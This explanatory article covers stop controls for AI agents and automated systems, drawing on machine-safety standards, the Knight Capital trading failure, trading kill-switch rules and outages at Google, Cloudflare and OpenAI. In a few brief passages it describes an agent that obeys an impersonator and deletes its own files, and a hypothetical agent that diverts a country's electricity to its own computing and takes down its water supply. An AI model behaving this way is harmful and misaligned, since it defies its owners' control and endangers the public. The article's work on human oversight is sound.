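# Kill switches and pause controls for AI in high-risk, customer-facing, employment and regulated work

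## What a stop control consists of

A stop control, popularly called a "kill switch", is any means of halting or limiting an AI system while it is running. Hospitals, banks, shops and employers now let AI systems flag patients, move money, answer customers and score staff, often without anyone checking each action first. When such a system goes wrong, the organisation using it has to halt it, find another way to do the work, and decide when the system is fit to run again. The button is a small part of a stop control, which covers all three tasks.

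In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that the word "switch" is misleading because it names a device, while stopping is something people and institutions do. Somebody has to settle what they can stop, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. In the cases where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop for physical harms and autonomous systems, and mostly the authority to stop for informational, economic and social harms. The percentages are probably rough because language models did the classifying, but they suggest that many organisations lack a person with the authority to stop a system more than they lack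 the technical means.

### Stopping, pausing and lesser measures

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent (software that acts through other systems as well as producing text) to read and pay refund requests, and the agent starts paying refunds that company policy forbids. The trade publication TechTarget uses nearly the same example in its guide to AI kill switches.

The retailer could stop the agent outright and cut off its access to the payment system. It could instead pause the agent, which also stops it but keeps the open cases and the queue so that it can resume after a check. With reduced function, the agent might keep answering questions about refunds while staff make the payments. The retailer could also roll the system back to an earlier version known to work. Rollback helps only if a later update introduced the fault, and it doesn't recover money already paid out.

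Overriding a single decision differs from stopping the system. When a supervisor reverses one refund, the agent carries on as before and the cause of the error remains. However, ten overrides in a morning for the same reason are reasonable grounds for a stop.

### The parts, in order

The control begins with a trigger, a condition set in advance that calls for a stop. For the refund agent, it might be a daily refund total above a fixed limit. Software can watch for the condition and act on it automatically, which engineers call a circuit breaker. The trigger is less dependable if a person has to interpret the signal. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, and the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.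 Perez concludes that a stop mechanism does nothing until somebody recognises the condition it exists for.

The next component is stop authority, the right to order a stop without asking anyone first. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical process to "qualified operators", although the worker standing next to the leak may see it first. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to authorize every employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one. A call centre could easily adopt the same split, but it would also need a way to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

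The mechanism is whatever cuts the system off. A language model only produces output, including requests for actions, and an ordinary program holds the passwords and carries out those requests. Revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection therefore works regardless of what the model produces. Telling the model to stop is much weaker, because the instruction is only one of many inputs that affect its output. TechTarget also places the switch outside the agent's reasoning. It says an agent should enter a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with the switch, because otherwise a network failure would leave the agent running where the switch can't reach it.

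A stop also has a scope, which can be one case, one customer, one function, one model or everything. Manual buttons typically shut down the whole agent, while a circuit breaker may cut off only the faulty part. If the only button stops everything, staff are likely to hesitate to press it over a handful of bad refunds.

The condition a system is left in after a halt matters as much as the halt itself. A system is in a safe state when it and the people relying on it come to no further harm. The EU's AI Act uses this term, requiring that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state". For the refund agent, this would mean that no payment is left half finished and every waiting request has a person responsible for it.

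That person is part of the fallback, the people or simpler system that take over while the AI is off. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and the population has no fallback for days. The retailer would have a smaller version of this problem if it dismissed its refund clerks when it deployed the agent, because nobody would get a refund while the agent was off.

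The last component is return to service, the checks and approvals required before a stopped system runs again. Aviation offers a well-developed example. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes and before any finding of cause. The order set no date for the fleet's return. The agency lifted it twenty months later, after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before it could fly. The return depended on proof that the airlines and the manufacturer had removed the risk, not on completion of the accident investigation. Perez finds no counterpart to this sequence in AI governance.

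### What machine safety contributes

Factory machines had stop buttons long before AI systems did, and an international standard, ISO 13850, sets out what they require. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) defines the emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers. It must be available at all times and override every other function, without disabling protections such as the release of trapped people. The machine stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Each button has a "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery it covers, which is the same idea as reach.

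The ISO clause most useful for AI says that the decision to press the button must not require any consideration of the effects. The designer therefore has to work out beforehand how fast the machine should slow down, in what order its parts should shut down, and which equipment has to keep running, such as a brake or the magnetic chuck that grips a workpiece. The operator can then act quickly. ISO also excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it forbids using the stop as a substitute for other safeguards. An organisation that tests its AI lightly because it can always switch the system off is making that substitution.

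A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), sorts stops into categories by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, written for the company's robot arms, describes this as an uncontrolled stop, in which each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, which is controlled, the power stays on until the arm has come to rest along its path, then goes off. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. According to *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, only categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in the event of danger.

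Software has rough equivalents of these categories. Revoking the refund agent's password in the middle of a payment is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the retailer would refuse new requests, let the agent finish or reverse the current payment, and then revoke the password. A pause that leaves the password valid resembles category 2, which the rule for machines suggests is the wrong choice while the agent is doing harm. The retailer can revoke the agent's access and still keep its state.

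Cutting the power soon stops a robot arm, but taking away an AI agent's password does not stop a payment instruction that has already reached the bank. Such an instruction is an in-flight action, meaning one that the AI has issued but other systems have not finished carrying out.

### When the halt itself does harm

Operators cannot just switch off a chemical plant. The material inside is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and the running process keeps it under control. Cutting the power without regard to that state can cause the explosion or gas release that operators want to prevent. They therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. As a backup, an automatic system moves the process to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also triggers that move, so a broken control tends to move the process towards safety.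 Perez sees a similar problem in AI agents, which leave behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions that somebody has to close in turn.

In the chemical plant, the danger comes from stopping too abruptly. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, the train stopped smoothly, but disaster followed an hour later because nothing held it in place.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied seven hand brakes and tested them, but left the locomotives' air brakes on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold the train by themselves. Seven were not enough, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* puts the number needed at 17 or more, possibly as many as 26. The engineer left the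 lead locomotive running, and its compressor kept the air brakes charged.

Then that locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, both in keeping with railway instructions, and the fire went out. The event recorder logged the engine's shutdown at 23:58:42 (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*). Nobody started another locomotive. Air leaked from the brakes at about one pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to set off the automatic brakes, and a safety device on the locomotive was not wired to apply them when the breakers opened. At 00:58:21 the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour, derailed near the centre of the town and killed 47 people.

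The shutdown worked as a response to the fire, but the engine was also holding the train, and nobody acted on that fact. The railway had sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives. The traffic controller he reported to was a qualified engineer who had secured trains at that spot. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists 18 causes and contributing factors, including poor training and weak oversight, so the shutdown was one of many factors. Even so, the case shows the purpose of ISO's odd clause. The firefighters followed their instructions without weighing the effects, as people in an emergency should be able to, but the railway had not weighed those effects for them.

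Other processes can likewise depend on an AI system without anyone noticing. For example, the refund agent might also be the only check that catches duplicate charges before they reach the bank. If nobody has written that down, whoever stops the agent will find out only afterwards.

### The arithmetic of delay

Two short formulas give a first estimate of what a slow stop costs:

*actions affected = action rate × stop time + in-flight actions*

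*harm = actions affected × error rate × cost per error*

Stop time runs from the first fault to the last harmful action the AI takes. It is the total time needed to detect the fault, decide to stop, activate the control, and get the command to every system that must carry it out. The count should include each action only once, under the action rate if it takes effect immediately and as an in-flight action if it is still waiting in another system.

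Suppose the refund agent pays 120 refunds an hour directly to customers' cards. Just after a fault begins, the agent also schedules a batch of 30 refunds to be paid through the bank that evening. Staff take 40 minutes to notice the fault and 15 to decide to stop the agent. Activating the stop takes 1 minute, and the command takes 4 to spread. The stop time is 60 minutes, so the fault affects 120 + 30 = 150 refunds. If one in five is wrong and each wrong refund costs $50, the loss is 150 × 0.2 × $50 = $1,500. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

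| Change | Stop time | Refunds affected | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 150 | 30 | $1,500 |
| The button works instantly | 55 min | 140 | 28 | $1,400 |
| Staff cancel the evening batch | 60 min | 120 | 24 | $1,200 |
| Staff notice after 10 minutes | 30 min | 90 | 18 | $900 |

TechTarget recommends that a kill switch take effect in fractions of a second. A perfect switch would save this retailer $100, and better monitoring would save six times as much. Fast activation matters far more when the system acts quickly. A system taking 100 actions a second would take 30,000 actions in the same five minutes it takes to activate the stop and for it to spread.

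The formulas assume a steady pace and a steady error rate, but a system that gets worse gradually has no clear first fault from which to start timing. They also leave out the harm that a stop can cause, such as a runaway train or delays to the four in five refunds that were correct.

The importance of each term depends on the kind of work. In high-risk work, such as treating patients, severity matters most, because a single error may do irreversible harm, and so may an hour without the system if there is no fallback. In customer-facing work, the high volume makes errors multiply quickly, and the public sees both the fault and the stop. Employment decisions affect the livelihoods of people who have less power than their employer. A worker who loses shifts because of a faulty score may be the first to know that something is wrong, but usually has no authority to stop the system and may not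 know that it exists, so detection takes longer. In regulated work, the law adds duties that continue while the AI is off, and the organisation may have to prove afterwards what it stopped, when, and on whose order. These kinds of work overlap. For example, a bank's lending system is both customer-facing and regulated.

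## Automated trading: Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the rules on kill switches

Trading firms had to work out how to stop runaway software years before companies gave language models access to their payment systems. The best-documented failure was on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 45 minutes, one of its programs built up billions of dollars of unintended positions, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The program was a conventional order router, but like today's AI agents, it acted at high speed and nobody approved each action.

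The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight's router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to the exchanges. Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag started the new function on servers that had the new code, but still started Power Peg on any server that didn't.

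By then Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled. It had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check, and nobody did. At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, employees generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

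When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 a second.

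### Searching for the cause with the router running

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they took much longer to decide what to do. The position was in an account that held shares from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from. Knight's monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not display the account's limit, and its figures lagged when volume was high. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

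Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which was reasonable because the trouble had started on the new code's first day. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

A rollback is only safe if the earlier version works under present conditions. Knight's old code was harmless as long as no order carried the flag, but by 1 August orders did. The technicians could not have known that without finding the cause. Disconnecting the router required no diagnosis, and they could have looked for the fault afterwards. A team running an AI agent can make the same mistake if it goes back to last month's model but keeps this month's instructions and tools, because it may never have tested that combination.

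The router handled at least one percent of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have held up many legitimate orders. That may have made people reluctant to disconnect it, although the SEC does not discuss this.

### What each minute cost

Spread evenly over 45 minutes, a loss of $460 million comes to $10.2 million a minute. On that assumption of a constant rate, earlier stops would have had these results:

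| Router stopped after | Loss | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $20 million | $440 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | none |

The true rate was probably lower at first, because the failed repair added more faulty servers partway through and a large unwanted position usually costs more per share to sell off than a small one. If so, the table understates what an early stop would have saved.

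Knight had set a $2 million position limit for the account, but had not connected it to anything that could block the router's orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together, these positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have tripped in about one second. A limit that tight might also have tripped on ordinary days, since the account held other positions as well. One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded profit and loss limits.

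### What the law already required

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, almost two years before the failure. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to limit their financial exposure systematically. Their controls must reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch duplicate orders and orders with an abnormal price or size. Each firm sets its own thresholds, a choice SEC staff described in 2014 as a matter of "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal note on Mondaq.

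Knight's compliance department had compared the firm's controls with the rule and concluded that Knight complied. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

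Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues.

That power alone would have done little for Knight, because most of the damage came from orders that had already become trades, and the router would have replaced any orders that staff cancelled. Article 15 of the regulation addresses the fault more directly. It requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions. The system then stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

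### How a trading kill switch works

The rules do not prescribe a sequence, but a full stop has to go roughly as follows.

1. The firm identifies the orders it wants to stop. Article 12 requires it to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for every order it has sent. Without that record, it could only cancel everything.
2. It blocks new orders by disabling the algorithm or closing the connection through which orders leave. In the UK, the PRA's *Algorithm approval process*, a statement by the regulator that supervises banks, sets an expectation of both manual and automatic controls that stop trading or cut off a user's access.
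3. It sends cancellations to the venues for orders that are still waiting. Some of those orders will trade before the cancellation arrives.
4. If the firm's own systems can't cancel the orders, the venue does so on request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) gives venues this duty, which also covers erroneous duplicates and members under suspension.
5. The firm compares its own records with those of the venues to establish what it now owns and owes.
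6. Staff manage the remaining positions under a plan that the firm must have prepared beforehand. A person, never the software, restarts trading.

*Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all of the firm's orders or any subset of them. The table shows the main levels at which a firm can act.

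| Level | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One order | An order that breaks a price, value or volume limit | The algorithm that sent it |
| One algorithm | Its orders everywhere, or in one share or market | The firm's other algorithms |
| One trader, desk or client | All orders from that source | Everyone else's trading |
| One venue | The firm's orders at that exchange | Its trading elsewhere |
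| The whole firm | All orders at all venues | Exposure from positions already open |

Firms have some freedom to decide who holds the kill switch. The PRA (2018) expects them to assign ownership of the switch. Under the EU regulation, compliance staff must have access to the switch or be able at any time to contact someone who does. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk team that does not report to that trader must both monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must arrive within five seconds.

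ESMA explained what independence means here in a February 2026 supervisory briefing, available from the Dutch regulator AFM. The head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department lacks the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. Knight relied mainly on its technology team to respond to the incident.

A stop of this kind leaves the firm's open positions untouched. After Knight's router stopped sending orders, the firm still had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, which left it with a $460 million loss. A stop also could not undo the effects on other investors. In 37 stocks, the price had moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

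Cancelling all open orders can add to the risk, for example by removing a sale that was meant to offset a purchase. Article 14 of the EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, much as a chemical plant has to reach a safe state when it shuts down.

### What supervisors have found since

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many of the firms ran these checks on an internal server, which blocked orders that broke a limit before they left the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not defined or documented who was responsible for them, some compliance staff understood them poorly, and some inventories of algorithms did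 not list who was approved to operate each one. The FCA required attestations (formal assurances from a firm) in two cases, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

The reviewers worked from self-assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings. This is decent evidence that the controls exist, but weaker evidence that they would contain a serious fault, because Knight's compliance staff had also reached a favourable conclusion from the firm's own inventory.

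FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reported more basic failings in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some firms had no reasonable order limits, and others had limits that were unreasonable for their type of business. Some could not show why they had chosen their figures. Others lacked adequate procedures for approving changes to a limit during the trading day, or for making sure that temporary changes were reversed. These failings concern a rule that had been in force for more than a decade. FINRA does not say how many firms had them, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

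The 2026 ESMA briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader and let the order proceed if the trader deliberately confirms it. Hard blocks are compulsory. To stop an algorithm caught in a loop from continuing to trade, ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

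In the most closely related enforcement case of 2026, the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000 in March after the firm introduced a new order system without connecting it to its software for detecting market abuse. Trades with an underlying value of about $3.05 billion went through in roughly four months without automated review. The firm noticed the problem in October 2024 but did not properly address it until May 2025. The case did not call for a kill switch, but as at Knight, a new system bypassed an existing control.

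Rule changes in the UK have been modest so far. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes proposals to move the UK's version of the trading-venue rules into the regulator's handbook and to add guidance on exchange outages.

In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. She also said that it is probably unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an agent takes.

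### How far the comparison with AI holds

A limit on orders works the same way whether a fixed formula or a language model chose the orders. The existing controls therefore apply almost unchanged to AI that trades, although firms may have to set them more cautiously.

Trading is unusually easy to stop. Every order has a price and a quantity, so software can add up the orders and compare the total with a limit. The orders leave through known connections, and every exchange has a routine way to cancel them. Few other kinds of work have all these features.

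The refund agent described earlier has most of them. The retailer can count its payments and cap them by the hour, but may not be able to recall money that has reached a customer's card. Spending is also easy to limit for an agent that buys supplies or places advertisements, but cancellation depends on the seller. An agent that sends bulk email can easily be limited to a set number of messages, but nobody can withdraw a message after delivery, so limiting the harm depends almost entirely on the cap.

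The comparison is much weaker for AI systems whose errors do not show up in the volume of their output. A chatbot can give a customer ruinous advice in a single reply. Software that scores job applicants or flags sick patients can process its usual number of cases while its results get steadily worse. A numeric limit would catch a surge in output, but that is seldom the main danger. Cancelling an output also does little once somebody has acted on it.

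Knight lacked a control that is worth copying more widely. The SEC observed that the firm had no way to compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Each child order might have looked normal, and Knight's existing price limit would not have caught them. The total was far too large because the router kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled. A retailer can make the same comparison by checking that refunds on a purchase never add up to more than its price. This doesn't show whether a particular refund was justified, but it catches a system stuck issuing repeated refunds without anyone having to estimate a normal day's activity.

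### When a limit stops sound work

Automatic limits will sometimes halt legitimate activity, which is the usual objection to them. Heavy trading after important news can look much like a malfunction, and a shop's refunds may jump because it has recalled a product.

For a firm like Knight, there is a strong financial case for accepting some needless halts. Suppose each one costs $100,000 in lost business, a figure chosen only for illustration. Stopping the router after two minutes would have saved about $440 million, enough to cover 4,400 needless halts, or one every trading day for more than 17 years. That saving depends on a rare disaster occurring, and the calculation could be very different where a halt delays medical treatment or wages.

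Firms can also reduce the disruption from needless halts. A soft block lets staff review the problem before trading stops, and a throttle on one algorithm leaves the rest of the firm working. The EU regulation allows a blocked order to proceed if it turns out to be sound. This exception must be temporary and cover a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and the risk function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

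The greater danger may be that, after a limit has interrupted good work a few times, people raise it to get through a busy afternoon and forget to lower it again. FINRA's list of failings includes this. ESMA expects firms to record how often each limit triggers, use those figures when they revise it, and involve risk and compliance staff in any change to a hard block. Temporary increases should expire automatically.

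## Cloud services: when the off switch itself fails

The trading rules assume that a kill switch works once somebody uses it. Three outages at large technology companies show how that assumption can fail. At Google, the switch worked but took half an hour to prepare and roll out. At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, using a kill switch caused the outage. At OpenAI, engineers found the cause within minutes but couldn't remove it because they couldn't get into the system they needed. None of these outages began with an AI model misbehaving, but AI systems run on the same kind of infrastructure, and stopping one will usually depend on the same mechanisms.

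### How engineers switch software off

The usual tool is a feature flag, a setting that a program reads while it runs. In the refund example, the program that carries out the agent's requests would check a setting such as "payments allowed" before each payment, and pay only if it was on. Staff could then stop all payments by changing that setting, without editing the program's code.

The alternative is to release a new version of the program without the function. This is a poor way to stop anything, because careful companies deliberately make releases slow. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published after two outages, describes the company's release process. A new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then from a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free service, and it must pass a check at each stage. These delays protect customers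 from a faulty update, but they would prolong a fault that is already doing harm.

A flag also takes time to work. Staff change it in a central store, but checking that store before every action would be slow, so servers usually keep a local copy, called a cache, and act on the old value until they refresh it. The spread time is the time from the change until the last server acts on it. If servers refresh once a minute, that is up to a minute, plus the length of any task that reads the flag only at the start. An agent that checks the flag once and then works through a 20-minute batch of refunds could keep issuing them for up to 21 minutes after staff switch payments off.

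Spreading changes quickly is also risky. At Cloudflare, a changed setting reaches 90% of servers within seconds, and in 2025 settings did not go through the staged release that the company required for new software. Both outages that led to its repair plan began when a bad setting went to the whole network at once.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing power and software to other businesses. Requests to its services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check, along with a "red button" that could turn that part of the program off. It installed the new code region by region and saw no problems, but only because the code would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none had yet.

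A policy change with some fields unintentionally left blank arrived on 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code in Service Control could not handle blank fields, so the service crashed repeatedly in every region.

According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had identified the cause within 10. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes, and its rollout was complete within 40. Preparing and rolling out the stop therefore took 30 of the 40 minutes, whereas in the refund example most of the stop time was spent noticing the fault. The report does not explain why an existing button needed 15 minutes of preparation, but a switch that slow is more like a software release than a flag.

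Google also said the new check should have had its own feature flag, off by default. Engineers could then have turned the check on gradually, starting with Google's internal projects, and would have caught the error before it reached customers.

The switch did not end the outage everywhere. In some larger regions, including us-central1, the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Programs normally avoid this with randomised exponential backoff. A program that fails to connect waits longer after each failure before trying again, and adds a random delay so that thousands of copies don't retry at once. Service Control lacked this, so engineers had to slow the restarts themselves and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

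The outage affected customers worldwide. Ventrata had trouble with web checkouts and payments, and TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) lists Spotify and some Cloudflare services among those affected. Google published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

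### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests on their way to customers' websites and blocks malicious ones. According to Cloudflare's incident report (2025), engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they decided to turn it off. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, and nobody needed it at the time.

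Cloudflare staff used a kill switch designed for malfunctioning firewall rules. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking or logging a request, but the testing tool relied on an "execute" rule, which makes the firewall run a further set of rules. Staff followed the written procedure, and Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but another piece of code then failed when it tried to read the missing results of the further set of rules. Visitors to the affected websites got an error instead of the page.

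The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The affected customers used an older version of Cloudflare's software together with a standard set of rules, and they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic the company serves. The coding error had gone unnoticed for years.

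The change and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, so most of the 25 minutes passed between the alert and the decision to reverse the change. In its repair plan, Cloudflare partly blamed its own security controls, which had kept staff from the tools they needed.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still favours kill switches, because every system eventually does something unexpected and operators need ways to change it while it runs. That seems right. The mistake was to use a switch that acts on the whole network within seconds when nothing was urgent. Turning the tool off on a few servers first would probably have exposed the error with little disruption.

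### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

The earliest of the three outages took down all of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT. The company ran its models on hundreds of groups of computers, called clusters, and used a program called Kubernetes to assign work to the machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which handles users' requests.

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the failure to a new monitoring service. Its settings caused every machine to send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, which was overwhelmed in the largest clusters when thousands of machines did this at once. OpenAI had tested the service the day before, but on a cluster too small to show the problem.

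The data plane could largely run without the control plane, but programs still needed the control plane for DNS, which they used to look up one another's network addresses. Each machine cached addresses that stayed usable for up to 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the new service spread to more clusters.

Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 in the afternoon, and by 3:16, when customers first noticed trouble, the engineers had identified the cause. They only needed to remove the monitoring service, but the command to do so had to go through the control plane, which was too busy to accept it. To relieve the load, they shrank the clusters, blocked new requests to the control plane, and gave it more computing capacity, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after the diagnosis. Some clusters were slow to recover because many services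 tried to download what they needed at once, much as Google's services did six months later.

OpenAI promised a way to access the control plane under any circumstances. In July 2025, it made another faulty change to a control-plane cluster and quickly reversed it. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports disruptions of about 20 minutes for one model and 35 minutes for search. This fault was much smaller than the earlier one, so the faster recovery is little evidence that the new access worked. The cluster mainly handled low-priority work, but it also managed some of the models that customers were using. A company that stopped such a cluster because it was labelled low-priority would unintentionally stop some customer-facing work too.

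### What a dependable switch needs

In all three cases, monitoring raised the alarm within minutes. Most of the delay came afterwards.

| Outage | First alarm or response | Time until full recovery | What held up the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | 2 minutes after the start | Up to 2 h 40 min in the slowest region | Preparing the switch, then overload on restart |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 minutes after the start | 25 min | Deciding on the reversal and getting access to tools |
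| OpenAI, December 2024 | 3 minutes before customers noticed | 4 h 22 min after customers noticed | No working route to the control plane |

The first requirement is that a stop control must not depend on the system it is meant to stop, including for login, network access or monitoring. When Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025, its test for telling people from bots failed too. Cloudflare used that test on its own login page, so many customers could not sign in to change their settings.

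A backup can fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. On 20 October 2026, a power cable failed outside a Google data centre in the London region, and the emergency generators did not start. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), the generators had an active controller and a standby. Both ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so both wrongly detected a healthy supply. The same reading also blocked staff when they tried to switch the supply remotely. The retailer in the refund example would have a similar problem if its main and backup switches used the same login service. It needs at least one way to stop the agent from outside the agent's platform, such as revoking its access at the payment system.

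The retailer should also list every kind of action the agent takes, such as paying a refund, scheduling a batch or changing an address, and test the switch on each at least once. Cloudflare's switch worked as designed, but code that ran afterwards failed, so the test has to cover the rest of the system as well as the function being stopped. It should also run at close to full scale, because OpenAI's problem did not show up in its small test cluster. Staff also need practice using the switch.

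Testing also measures the spread time, which the organisation can use to estimate the damage done after somebody orders a stop. At 120 refunds an hour, the refund agent would make about 2 payments during Cloudflare's one minute and 60 payments during the half hour that Google needed.

Somebody then has to confirm that the stop took effect. In July 2025, a user on Microsoft's help forum (Microsoft Learn, 2025) described an AI job that the system listed as cancelled and then, a few minutes later, as completed, with the full answer attached. A volunteer moderator called this a known limitation. One forum post isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, but a "cancelled" label isn't proof that the work has stopped. The best place to check is where the harm would occur. The retailer should look for new payments in its bank account, because the agent's dashboard may only record that somebody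 pressed the button. Google's generator controllers measured voltage in the wrong place, on the supply side of an open circuit breaker, so they detected power that was not reaching the building.

It is easier to confirm that a command worked if the command has a precise meaning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has separate commands for draining and pausing in its testing software. UK AISI's *Control Channel* explains that "drain" starts no new work but lets current work finish, while "pause" can also hold the work in progress. Some activity is normal after a drain, but activity after a full pause means the command has failed.

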